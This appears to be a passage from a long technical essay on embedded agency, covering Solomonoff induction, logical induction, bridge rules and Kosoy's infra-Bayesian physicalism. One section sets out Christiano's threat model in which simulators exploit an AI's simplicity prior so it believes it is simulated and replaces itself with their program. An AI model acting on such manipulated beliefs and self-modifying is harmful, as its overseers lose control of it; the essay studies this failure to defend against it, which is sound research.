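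If she is right, short laws aren't enough. An agent that has to leave out programs requiring too much computation needs its universe to take little computation to run, as well as to be simple. The simplicity of our universe might suggest that the Solomonoff prior suits it, but short laws don't show that the universe takes little computation to run.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest a more lenient reading of a Bayesian's hypotheses, as experts whose advice the agent weighs. If an expert starts with weight π, the agent's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most log₂(1/π) bits, whatever the world is like. On this view, AIXI doesn't have to assume that the world is computable, only that the predictors it competes with are. A bounded agent can likewise do almost as well as the best expert it can run, without believing that any of them is right. But this doesn't help the reply much, because the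 agent can't run the exact description of the universe and so can't consult it as an expert. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the bound covers only predictions, and that the known results about how well AIXI acts still assume realizability.

A related claim about agents' models of themselves, called *irreflexivity*, is that an agent can't specify a hypothesis that has greater computational complexity than the agent itself. The term comes from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 blog post that introduces infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of agents whose hypotheses can leave some matters open. The post's word "specify" is too strong, since anyone can specify a perfect chess player in a page or two, but the claim makes more sense with "evaluate" instead. An agent that has an hour to make a prediction can't use a hypothesis that takes two hours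 to give one.

The post concludes that two agents can't have perfect models of each other. If Bob and a powerful predictor called Omega had perfect models of each other, Bob would also have a perfect model of himself. The post applies the same reasoning to agents that modify themselves, since they need a model of what they are modifying.

These conclusions depend on there being no faster way to predict the agents' behaviour than to run their reasoning. Suppose that Bob thinks for an hour about every bet he is offered and always declines. Omega can predict this instantly, and so can Bob. So irreflexivity doesn't hold for every agent, but it probably holds for agents whose thinking is useful, because an agent that could quickly predict its own conclusions wouldn't need to do the thinking.

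Kosoy has pointed out that an environment that does a lot of computing is a problem even when the agent is separate from it, as Alexei is from his video game. The word "irreflexivity" may obscure this by suggesting that the difficulty comes from the agent being part of the world. If Alexei's game contains computer-controlled opponents that each do as much computing as he does, he generally can't work out exactly what they will do, even though nothing in the game depends on what goes on in his head. An embedded agent always has this problem, unless there are shortcuts, because its world does all of the agent's computing and more. Removing the self-reference, as reflective oracles do, would not reduce the computing needed to predict the world.

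### Is it the hypothesis or the class that makes learning hard?

A commenter on the 2025 post accepted that a learner can't simulate something that takes more computation than the learner has, but questioned whether learning always requires exact simulation. The commenter's example uses graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. An unknown function assigns a number to every graph, and the learner knows it is one of two functions. One gives the size of the largest *clique*, a set of points that are all linked to each other. The other gives the size of the largest *independent set*, a set of points with no links between them.

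Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either function for large graphs, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. But a learner that can choose which graphs to ask about can tell the two functions apart with one question, by asking about a graph of 100 points in which every point is linked to every other. If the answer is 100, the function gives the size of the largest clique, and if the answer is 1, it gives the size of the largest independent set. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the class as a whole, not on how hard individual hypotheses are to compute.

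The example works because the learner chooses the graph. In a large graph where a coin flip decides each link, the largest clique and the largest independent set are nearly always about the same size. The answer would then tell the learner very little, and the learner would have to compute both numbers to use it. The example also shows that a learner can find the right hypothesis without being able to predict with it. After one question, it knows for certain which function is right, but it can't work out the number for a new graph with a thousand points.

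Physicists are often in the same position. They can't calculate from the Standard Model what a thunderstorm will do, but they can test their laws in cases where the calculation is easy, such as the orbit of two stars. At most, this example supports the simple-laws reply by showing that an agent able to choose its experiments might identify the true laws of its world even if it can't calculate most of what follows from them.

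Kosoy answered that the reader's point was true but mostly immaterial, because such cases are rare outside contrived examples. She considers it "extremely implausible" that anyone could find a class of hypotheses that is possible to specify in practice, is feasible to learn, and includes an exact description of the real universe. By "possible to specify in practice" she means that we could build the learning algorithm without already knowing everything about the universe. We need learning algorithms because there is a lot we don't know, and because writing down even what we do know would take too much work. The class therefore has to be extremely broad and mostly uninformative.

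We can test both positions by sorting the examples according to how much computation their hypotheses take and how hard it is to learn which hypothesis is right.

| | Class easy to learn | Class hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses cheap to evaluate | A coin with one of 101 possible biases | A generator with one of 2^128 possible seeds |
| Hypotheses costly to evaluate | The two functions on graphs, if the learner chooses the graph | All programs of up to 1,000 bits, however long they run |

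Every cell has an example, so the reader is right that the amount of compute each hypothesis needs doesn't determine how hard a class is to learn. But this doesn't help the reply, because the generator shows that a world can be simple and easy to compute even though no feasible learner can learn it. Kosoy's description of Bayesian agents may even be too generous. A feasible agent can't learn every world that is easy to compute, so it has to settle for a narrower class.

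Kosoy's answer is a claim about plausibility and not a proof. She doesn't give a precise definition of being specifiable in practice, and it is possible to meet any two of her conditions:

- A class that contains only the true laws is easy to learn and includes the universe, but we would have to know the laws before we could write it down.
- The class of all programs of up to 1,000 bits is easy to specify, and it includes the universe if the full description is as short as we have assumed. But it has more than 10^301 members.
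- The class of 101 coin biases is easy to specify and to learn, but the universe isn't in it.

An intermediate case is harder to rule out. Physicists found general relativity and the Standard Model without trying 10^301 alternatives, so they could conceivably draw up a list of a few thousand candidates one day that includes the true laws. If an agent could tell the candidates apart with experiments whose results are easy to calculate, it might come close to meeting all three conditions. It would still have to know the starting state of the universe and its own place in it, and "learning" would have to mean only finding out which hypothesis is true.

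The guarantee that comes with realizability requires more, because the agent's forecasts have to approach those of the true hypothesis. Suppose an agent in our universe keeps coming across the output of cryptographic generators with new seeds. If its forecasts approached the true probabilities of everything it observes, it would eventually predict most of that output, and a feasible agent that did this would have broken the generators. So if the generators are secure, no feasible agent in this position can learn the exact universe in the sense of the guarantee, unless its designers built in the seeds. This proof makes a stronger case than Kosoy does, but it depends on the unproved assumptions behind cryptography.

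Demski and Garrabrant have some sympathy for the objection that a theory of ideal reasoning doesn't have to be about agents we could build. Their complaint about AIXI is its size, not that nobody could run it. But they add that what makes a model intractable sometimes also makes it too different from the thing we want to understand. AIXI does well because its hypothesis class contains the world and it knows everything that follows from each hypothesis. A scaled-down AIXI would do roughly the same thing with a class that is roughly good enough, but they believe embedded agents also have to solve different kinds of problems. An agent that has the true laws but can't run them faces one of these problems as soon as it makes an observation, because it doesn't know the probability those laws gave to what it saw, which it needs to apply Bayes' rule.

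## Can an agent know the laws and be uncertain only of their consequences?

A defender of the simple-laws reply can accept that the agent will never run its description of the world. The agent could store the laws as a sentence it knows to be true and be uncertain about whatever it hasn't yet worked out from them.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain this kind of uncertainty with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. That uncertainty is empirical, and only an observation can remove it. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we may be unsure just because we haven't done the calculation. This uncertainty is *logical*, and we can remove it by thinking alone. According to the proposal, the agent's class contains the true world, with as much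 weight as we like, and all the agent's remaining ignorance is logical.

### Credit for predictions nobody has worked out

An agent can't apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis if it can't calculate the probability that the hypothesis gave to the agent's observations, because the rule uses that probability to update the agent's credence in the hypothesis.

Suppose that laws A and B each determine, by a long computation, every bit the agent sees, and that A is true. An agent that could do the computations would drop B as soon as a bit differed from B's prediction, probably within the first few observations. If the agent can't do them, its best estimate for every bit is one half under either law. Each observation then multiplies the weights of both laws by one half, so after a million observations the odds between A and B haven't changed.

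The agent can judge the laws only by the consequences it can calculate, such as the orbit of two stars. If two candidate sets of laws, A and B, agree on all of these consequences, no evidence will tell the agent which is correct.

An agent may also realize only later that data it already has supports a theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts when Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference, and physicists counted the old observations as strong evidence for the new theory. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian never makes such late discoveries, because it would have scored every possible theory against the orbit as soon as the data came in. A limited agent needs a way to rescore its theories whenever it finishes a calculation, which Bayes' rule doesn't provide.

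### Bit number 2^60

Now suppose the agent knows both the generator that produces its data and the seed, so it has nothing left to learn from observation. By tomorrow it has to give a probability that bit number 2^60 is a 1. Some generators let a computer jump to any position, but this one has to produce all the earlier bits first. At a billion bits per second, that takes more than 36 years.

The sensible probability to assign to either value of the bit is one half, but the laws of probability don't allow it. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1+1=2. Given the program and the seed, the bit's value is also a mathematical fact, so the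 only permitted probabilities are 0 and 1, and the agent can't tell which is right.

The agent also lacks the guarantee that came with realizability, because its forecast of one half doesn't come from its hypothesis. Under that guarantee, it would lose no bits over its whole life, since it gives the true world a weight of 1. Instead it loses one bit on this question and another on every later question like it.

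### A prior over mathematics

The obvious fix is to also give the agent a prior over mathematical facts. The agent would assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic and rule out possibilities as it proved theorems.

No program can compute such a prior if the prior must give probability 1 to every sentence provable from the axioms of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence they refute. Suppose a program P did this. Using the same trick that defeats every computable predictor, we write a program Q that runs P to get the probability of the sentence "Q outputs 1", then outputs 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. Since Q always finishes, we can prove what it outputs by following its steps. P must therefore give the sentence probability 1 if Q outputs 1 and 0 if Q outputs 0, which contradicts the rule Q uses to choose its output.

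So any prior the agent can compute gets some of the logic wrong. The agent could try to correct this as it goes by dropping every possibility that conflicts with a theorem it has just proved, but its beliefs may never settle. Suppose the agent gives even odds to a conjecture A. Let B be a theorem it hasn't proved yet, to which it gives a probability of one half whether or not A is true. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is a theorem too, and the agent might prove this first. It then drops the cases where A is true and B is false. These make up half the probability it gave to A, so the odds on A are halved.

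Ten proofs like this, each with a different theorem in place of B, reduce the probability of A to about one in a thousand. But "if A is false, then C" is also provable for any theorem C, and each proof of that form doubles the odds on A. Twenty of those would then raise the probability of A above 99.9%. Someone choosing the order of the proofs could push the agent's belief up and down forever without telling it anything false, because the trick with Q can always produce another suitable theorem to which the agent assigns a probability of at most about one half.

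### Prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues' method, known as *logical induction* or *Garrabrant induction*, treats the agent's probabilities as market prices and doesn't require them to be consistent from the start. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and a probability of 0.5 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents.

Each day, a *deductive process*, such as a search through longer and longer proofs, adds theorems to a list, and the agent posts its prices. *Traders* are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. On day n, a trader must finish its calculations in time polynomial in n, so traders can run for longer on later days.

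To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, we consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the amount it could ever have lost under these labellings is bounded, but the amount it could have gained is not. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

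For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most ten dollars, and every later purchase earns a sure profit of 50 cents. In a market that meets the criterion, the price can't stay at 50 cents.

Traders' orders have to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, given a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could make money at any price by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. If a trader's orders change continuously from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, there must be a price in between where it does neither, and the market can post that price. Reflective oracles deal with the liar machine in a similar way.

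Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute prices that meet the criterion. Each day, the program admits one more trader from a list of all the efficient traders. It enters copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on, and gives less weight to larger budgets and to traders further down the list. It then adds up all their orders, as if they came from one giant trader. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant's orders can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The giant's total gain is then less than a dollar, however long the market runs. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the giant could too, so none can.

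### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of Conjecture A kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents on every swing. Its price therefore can't go up and down forever. In the limit, the prices also obey all the laws of probability.

The agent can also recognize patterns long before it can prove them. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes much longer on each new input, and suppose no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and we could prove it by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches one dollar, even if the program would not finish running on input n until long after day n.

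The relevant result for questions like the one about bit 2^60 concerns sequences that look random. Suppose that on day n we ask about a digit of π so far along that the agent has no time to calculate it. If no trading strategy can pick out a group of these digits where sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. For bits that look like coin flips, the price approaches 50 cents. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to programs that can use more and more memory, because a generator with fixed memory eventually repeats itself. One half is therefore a good answer in a precise sense, although the laws of probability don't allow it.

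None of these results requires the agent to have a true hypothesis. A Bayesian hypothesis has to cover every observation, but a trader can use a single fact and ignore the rest. For example, if exactly three of every seven sentences in some long series are true, a trader can trade on that fact alone whenever the seven prices don't add up to three dollars. The agent's prices will come to fit this pattern even if nobody can tell which three are true. The proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the prices had a particular fault, and they don't assume that any trader gives the right probability to every sentence.

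### What the guarantees leave out

All these results describe what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that meets the criterion still meets it if we set every price to zero for one day. So the criterion guarantees nothing about tomorrow's price for bit number 2^60, or about any other single question on a particular day. The Solomonoff predictor, by comparison, has a definite limit on its total error.

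The algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds its prices by trying one set after another until one is suitable, and it must account for every trader admitted so far. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theory describes reasoners that don't have time to work everything out, but the algorithm is too slow for any physical agent to run for long.

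An agent that wants to predict the physical world could add the laws of physics and its own observations to its axioms. The price of any sentence that these prove or disprove would then eventually go to one or zero dollars. But if working out tomorrow's weather from the laws takes a billion years, the agent will see the weather long before it finishes the calculation. It can predict the weather in time only by using patterns it can find without doing the full calculation.

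Logical induction also doesn't specify how the agent should act. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't even identify which questions are worth thinking about.

### Giving the agent a computer

Kosoy has proposed an alternative, *Turing reinforcement learning*, that treats calculation as a kind of experiment. The agent can run programs on a computer. Choosing a program is an action, and the program's output is an observation. The agent doesn't need a probability for every sentence of arithmetic, because it can learn how the computer behaves the same way it learns about anything else. It may also discover that the outputs of some programs match what happens later in the outside world.

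Since running a program is an action, the agent can weigh the resources a calculation uses against the value of the answer. When asked about bit number 2^60, it might run the generator for a minute, notice that the bits look like coin flips, and answer with a probability of one half instead of waiting 36 years.

But the computer is now part of the agent's environment, so the agent needs hypotheses about it. An exact hypothesis would have to give the correct output of every program the agent might ask the computer to run, including programs that need far more computation than the agent can do, so the agent can't evaluate it. The agent can evaluate the hypothesis that every bit of the generator's output has an even chance of being a 1, but that hypothesis is false. The logical uncertainty has become uncertainty about the environment, and the environment still isn't realizable. The agent would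 need a way of learning that works even when none of its hypotheses is exactly right.

### Bayesians with unlimited patience

Some philosophers ask how much of Bayesianism is left if we require only that a program could compute the agent's beliefs, however long it took. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, defends this requirement as a compromise. No one can fully meet ideal Bayesian norms, while norms that account for an agent's memory and speed vary between agents. Every agent we know of is limited to what a program can compute, so Lopez-Wild argues that a norm no program can follow doesn't apply to any real agent.

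This standard is generous to the simple-laws reply, because it would let the agent spend 36 years on the bit. But Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that even an agent with unlimited time may have to choose between predicting well and having the truth in its prior. Belot considers agents that watch an endless sequence of bits and know that some program generates it. A sequence is *self-describing* if it starts with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program number k on a standard list generates the entire sequence. In such a world, the opening bits specify the exact law. A simple learner can guess 0 until the first 1 appears, which is its only mistake, then count the 0s, find the program and run it.

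The agent knows that some program generates its data. Belot proves that if a computable Bayesian's prior reflects this knowledge, by giving all its probability to sequences that programs generate, then there are self-describing sequences on which the Bayesian never stops making mistakes.

A different computable Bayesian can copy the simple learner's guesses by using a strange prior. For each bit, the agent starts with a probability of one half and runs the learner's calculation. If the calculation takes one step, the agent moves the probability by 1/100 towards the learner's answer; if it takes two, by 1/1000, and so on. The more probable bit is then always the learner's guess.

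This agent eventually guesses every bit correctly, but it never gives the correct bit a probability above 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits on every observation, which is hardly better than giving even odds. Its prior also gives every complete sequence a probability of zero, so its world isn't realizable. Self-describing sequences are admittedly contrived, and Belot leaves open how well the first kind of Bayesian could do if its mistakes only had to become rarer and rarer.

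### Do the true laws explain the agent's success?

A defender of the reply could give the agent the true laws and have it use logical induction to assign probabilities to their consequences, in the form of market prices. This may be a reasonable way for an agent to think, but it doesn't make the agent's world realizable. All the theorems about logical induction would still hold if we removed the laws of physics from the agent's axioms, because they compare the agent's prices with what efficient traders can detect.

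Knowing the laws would still help the agent prove more about the world and do well wherever the calculations are short. But its guarantee would be that no efficient trader can exploit its prices, which is a substitute for realizability. Demski and Garrabrant also expect that Emmy will have to revise her beliefs in ways that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework. Three years after Garrabrant and his coauthors released *Logical Induction*, he and Demski still listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems for embedded agents.

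## How much must be added to say where in the world the agent is?

Even with unlimited computing power to work out everything its laws imply, the agent can't predict what it will see next. The laws describe what fields and particles do everywhere, and they apply to the agent's camera just as they do to any other matter. A hypothesis has to predict the agent's observations, so it also needs a *bridge rule*, which specifies where the agent is and how physical states there become its observations. Kosoy told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the laws of physics alone "are not a valid hypothesis".

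An agent in a Rule 110 universe with a million cells might observe the same cell at every tick. The law takes eight bits to specify, and the bridge rule, which is the number of the observed cell, takes twenty. An agent that knew the law and the whole starting row but not its cell's number could work out every future row, but it could predict its next observation only as a probability, based on the fraction of 1s in the next row.

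If the agent acts, the bridge rule must also turn the agent's outputs into physical events, such as signals to a motor. But the laws already determine which signal the agent's computer will send, so the hypothesis needs a further rule for what would happen if the computer sent a different one.

The simple-laws reply counted only the laws and the starting state, so we need to know how much a bridge rule would add.

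### From the Sun to the string of all numbers

Moving to a bigger picture of the universe usually makes the laws simpler and the bridge rule longer. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates this with the history of astronomy. A small child's map always has the child at its centre, at coordinates (0,0,0). A map centred on the Earth has to specify each person's position. The heliocentric model puts the Sun at the centre, so it also has to specify which planet we are on and how to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions in our sky. Astronomers accepted the longer bridge rule because the model of the planets' motion became so much simpler. In modern cosmology, our Sun is one star among billions in one galaxy among billions, so the bridge rule must also specify our galaxy and our star.

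If we continue in this direction, the laws can become almost trivial. Take the one-line program from earlier that prints every whole number, and have it write them in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, as one endless string:

11011100101110111…

This string contains every finite pattern of bits. If some finite pattern could record our whole universe from beginning to end, the string contains that recording, along with a recording of every other possible universe.

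But the agent can't use the string to predict anything, and Hutter says that such a theory of everything is really a theory of nothing. Every pattern of a given length appears in the string equally often, so whatever the agent has seen so far is followed by a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time. To make predictions, the agent would have to know its place in the string. Our universe's recording is itself a binary number, and its place in the list of binary numbers is that same number, so giving the location takes as many bits as writing out the recording.

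He therefore proposes to judge theories by their total length. One program, q, generates the universe, and another, s, reads the universe and outputs what the observer sees. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, we should choose the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

The string of all numbers has the shortest q but a very long s. The program that runs every possible program in turn, which we used earlier to show that a short universe can contain very long agents, has a shorter q and s together, but is no improvement on an ordinary physical theory. Its s has to specify the program that generates our universe, so the total is the length of such a theory plus a small constant.

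### Counting the bits

Hutter estimates that around 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed. If we list them by date of birth, the Sun's number takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for the known physics would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Our working figure of 1,000 bits for the full description is therefore probably much too low, and the 111 bits of location would add less than one percent to the length of the program.

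These 111 bits don't include the definitions of a star and a person. A simulation of the universe produces values of fields, not a list of stars, planets and people, so the bridge rule would need to define a star in terms of fields to use the Sun's number, and define a person to use the person's number.

Coordinates avoid this. The smallest distance and time that physicists generally consider meaningful are the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, and the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds. The observable universe is about 93 billion light-years across, so its volume is about 8 × 10^184 cubes with sides of one Planck length. Its age of 13.8 billion years is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times. That makes nearly 10^246 cells of space and time, and identifying one of them takes about 820 bits. The region was smaller in the past, but correcting for this saves only a couple of bits. Giving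 a location to the nearest millimetre and millisecond, which is precise enough for a camera, takes about 370 bits.

Specifying a point in space and time therefore takes little information, but a bridge rule also has to turn the physics at that point into observations. It must specify which way the camera faces, how light of each colour becomes a number, and how to follow the camera when somebody moves it. Kosoy called this translation "something monstrous" in her interview with Filan. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws (*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*).

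The rule doesn't have to imitate the camera's lens and software, because the simulation of the universe already includes them. It might only have to read the electric charges in a particular memory chip, whose cells sit in a regular grid. Such a rule might be shorter than Hutter's 16,000 bits of physics, but this is a guess, because nobody has written one out.

Chance makes the description longer still. If quantum fluctuations determined where galaxies formed, the laws give almost no probability to a camera being at any particular set of coordinates, because that spot is empty space in nearly all the histories they allow. A bridge rule made of coordinates would need a list of enough chance outcomes to put the Earth in the right place, which adds one bit for every event with even odds. (In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every outcome happens in some branch of the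 universe, the list selects our branch.) Hutter accepts that quantum randomness adds "huge additive constants" to the length of a theory that has to reproduce the observations exactly.

The list could be very long, but the bridge rule could instead describe the agent and search for it in whatever universe chance produces. Describing the agent well enough to recognize it might take thousands or millions of bits, but that number wouldn't grow with the size or age of the universe. An agent with a few gigabytes of memory could store that many bits, so the need for a bridge rule doesn't make the exact description too big to fit. But because the bridge rule adds length, the weight of the true hypothesis depends only partly on how simple the laws are.

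### Is a longer hypothesis harder to learn?

A defender of the reply could say that the extra length hardly matters. Solomonoff's limit on a predictor's total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the true program, so a thousand extra bits in the bridge rule add at most about a thousand bits of loss, which is little compared with the millions of bits a video camera delivers each second. Kosoy and Appel answer this argument by saying that learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict.

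Their example is a game in which the agent gets a reward for entering the right n-digit password and can try again after a wrong guess. With twelve digits there are a trillion possible passwords, so a hypothesis needs only about 40 bits to specify the right one. But an agent that starts with no idea of the password needs half a trillion attempts on average, which would take about 16,000 years at one per second.

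The agent predicts very well during all this time, because it expects each attempt to fail and is right every time except the last. If it gives every password the same probability and never repeats one, its total loss is exactly log₂(10^12), or about 40 bits, no matter which attempt succeeds. The limit on prediction loss holds even though the agent may go thousands of years without a reward.

However, an agent can learn most of what a bridge rule contains more easily than it can learn a password. It can find out where it is by looking around, and what its motors do by making small movements and seeing what changes. Each observation rules out many possibilities, whereas a wrong password rules out only itself. So the password example refutes the claim that an agent that acts can always learn extra bits easily, but it doesn't show that the bits of a bridge rule are hard to learn.

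Kosoy and Appel also object to the kind of reasoning that bridge rules lead to. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera of an AI that uses a simplicity prior, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which the constants of nature change. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than the true one, because "all the pixels are black" is a very short condition to state in terms of observations. If the exception takes 20 bits to write, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the true one's weight. A physicist would give it far less weight, because a towel on one particular camera is extremely complicated to describe in terms of quantum fields.

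### Simulations with a better address

Long bridge rules are worrying mainly because a false hypothesis may have a shorter one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how this could happen, and Kosoy explained his argument to Filan. In this scenario, the inhabitants of a universe with simple laws want to influence ours. They guess that someone here will build a powerful AI with a simplicity prior, so they simulate what this AI would see and write the results somewhere that takes few bits to specify, such as the spins of a conspicuous set of electrons.

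The AI now has two hypotheses that fit all its observations. In the first, it is a computer on Earth, and the bridge rule is long and looks arbitrary. In the second, its observations come from those electrons, and the bridge rule is short. If the second hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, it gets 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much weight, and the AI is practically certain that it is in the simulation.

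This does no harm as long as the simulation matches our world. But the simulators can choose when to make it differ. They could have the simulation predict that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they designed. When the prediction turns out to be false, the AI drops the hypothesis, but by then it has replaced itself.

The true world is realizable in this story, and the standard guarantee holds. The AI makes one serious error, loses about 100 bits, and would predict correctly from then on if the error had not destroyed it. The guarantee limits the total size of the errors regardless of which ones matter, so an adversary can concentrate all the permitted error in a single decision.

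It is hard to say how likely such a hypothesis is to outweigh the true one, because nobody has calculated how many bits it takes to specify the laws of the simulators' universe or to identify this AI among all the agents they might simulate. The figure of 100 bits is therefore only an illustration. Kosoy argues that the simulation hypothesis saves bits because it explains the agent's position, which the true hypothesis treats as arbitrary. If the agent is on Earth, nothing explains why it is this computer and not a clump of dust in outer space, whereas if it is in the simulation, it sees what it sees because the simulators wanted to attack an AI in exactly this position. She admits that the argument sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

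### A prior in two parts

Kosoy has sketched a prior that would take away this advantage. It draws the physics and the bridge rule separately, in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number n, with a probability proportional to n^(−1−α) for some very small α.
3. Build a finite automaton with n states, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table, and fill in the table at random.
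4. Feed the output of the physics program through the automaton to get the agent's observations.

The physics has to be short but may take any amount of computing, while the bridge rule may be very long but must take little computing, since the automaton does one lookup per symbol. A small α makes large automata common. With α = 0.01, about 87 percent have more than a million states. Every table of a given size is equally likely, so a simulation no longer gets extra weight for having a bridge rule that is shorter to describe.

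Kosoy acknowledges that this is still a kind of simplicity prior and differs from Solomonoff's only by a constant factor, but the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor. She thinks it should be possible to prove that two agents in the same universe who use this prior and have roughly the same information will reach similar beliefs.

Christiano had considered a similar idea and run into trouble with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. If long bridge rules are not penalized, a hypothesis could combine a trivial physics that runs all programs with a bridge rule that selects the right one. This would be like the string of all numbers, except that the length of the location would not be counted.

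Kosoy replied that the automaton needs a particular arrangement of about n states to select an n-bit program, and that the chance of finding this arrangement in a random table with m states is roughly m^(−n). With 1,000 states and a 100-bit program, this is about 10^(−300), whereas the Solomonoff prior gives the same program about 10^(−30). A hypothesis therefore loses weight by moving its physics into the bridge rule.

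This seems to answer the objection, but Christiano also doubted the general strategy. He pointed out that a universal prior is predictably wrong about more than bridge rules. For example, it depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the designers missed. Kosoy thought that most flaws would be harmless, since a bias in the prior would also favour simulators who share the bias and so aim at the wrong targets. Neither had a proof. The prior also doesn't solve the problem of computing power, because the agent would still have to run the physics.

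### When one robot becomes two

So far we have assumed that the bridge rule has one right place to specify. If the world contains several copies of the agent with the same memories, there may be no single right place, even for an agent that knows the physics exactly.

Kosoy studies this with a variant of the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the world is in one of several states and each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. In her *anthropic* version, one step can lead to several states at once, each with its own copy of the agent. She claims that in general no single Bayesian hypothesis matches what the average copy sees.

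Her first example has two states, A and B, and no choices. A robot in state A moves to B. A robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B, both with the original's memories. If we start with one robot in A, it is in B after one step, and after two steps one robot remembers ABA and another remembers ABB. We can then ask what share of the robots remember that their third state was A.

| Steps taken | Robots | Robots whose third state was A | Share |
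|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 38.5% |

A Bayesian hypothesis must give one fixed probability to the third state being A, and no number is right for every row. But the share settles at about 38.2 percent, as does the share that went from B to A at any other early step, so a robot that uses this figure will be close to right in the long run. Kosoy noticed this and concluded that such a hypothesis always exists if the robots have no choices and every state can eventually lead to every other. Her first example therefore doesn't support the general claim.

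Her second example, restated here with coins, includes choices. Each robot tosses a fair coin and then presses one of two buttons. The red button copies the robot if the coin landed heads, and the blue button copies it if the coin landed tails. Suppose 1,000 robots toss coins and 500 get heads. If they all press red, 1,000 robots will remember heads and 500 will remember tails, so a robot picked at random saw heads with probability 2/3. If they all press blue, the probability is 1/3.

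The robots know the physics of the coin perfectly, but the share that remember heads depends on a button they press after the toss. In an ordinary hypothesis, the probability of an observation can depend only on earlier actions, so heads must have the same probability whichever button the robot presses next. The hypothesis could predict the next button from the robot's habits, but it would go wrong whenever those habits changed.

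The mismatch also affects what the robots learn. After a thousand rounds of pressing red, the average robot remembers about 667 heads. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time fits this record better than the true hypothesis by about 82 bits. If both hypotheses were in the robot's class with similar weights, the robot would become certain of the false one.

So Kosoy's claim holds in this case if we want hypotheses to match the memories of the average copy. We could object that this is the wrong test, because exactly half the robots see heads when the coins land, before anyone presses a button. The fair-coin hypothesis is right if we score each forecast once per toss, and wrong if we score it once for every copy that later remembers the toss. The laws of physics don't determine which way of scoring is correct, so the bridge rule must specify that too.

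Kosoy's solution is to use a hypothesis that leaves some matters open and treats the environment as if it could foresee the agent's choices. She expects this to work for any fixed way of weighting the copies, so the agent wouldn't need to decide how to count them.

### Looking for one's own program

Kosoy and Appel want to do without bridge rules. In their theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis describes the world from outside, without reference to the agent's observations. It is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of all programs, and it links the two. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, the agent doesn't know what the screen will show or what the program will output, but it knows that they will agree.

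The agent uses this link to work out which programs the universe is running. Suppose a program can output either 0 or 1. The agent compares what the physical world would be like in each case. If a lamp would certainly be on given a 0 and certainly off given a 1, something in the world must be running the program. If the output makes no difference to anything physical, there is no reason to think anything is running it. In an intermediate case, the lamp might be on with probability 0.9 given a 0 and 0.3 given a 1. These probabilities differ by 0.6, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6. The *bridge transform* is the mathematical operation that performs this test on a whole hypothesis.

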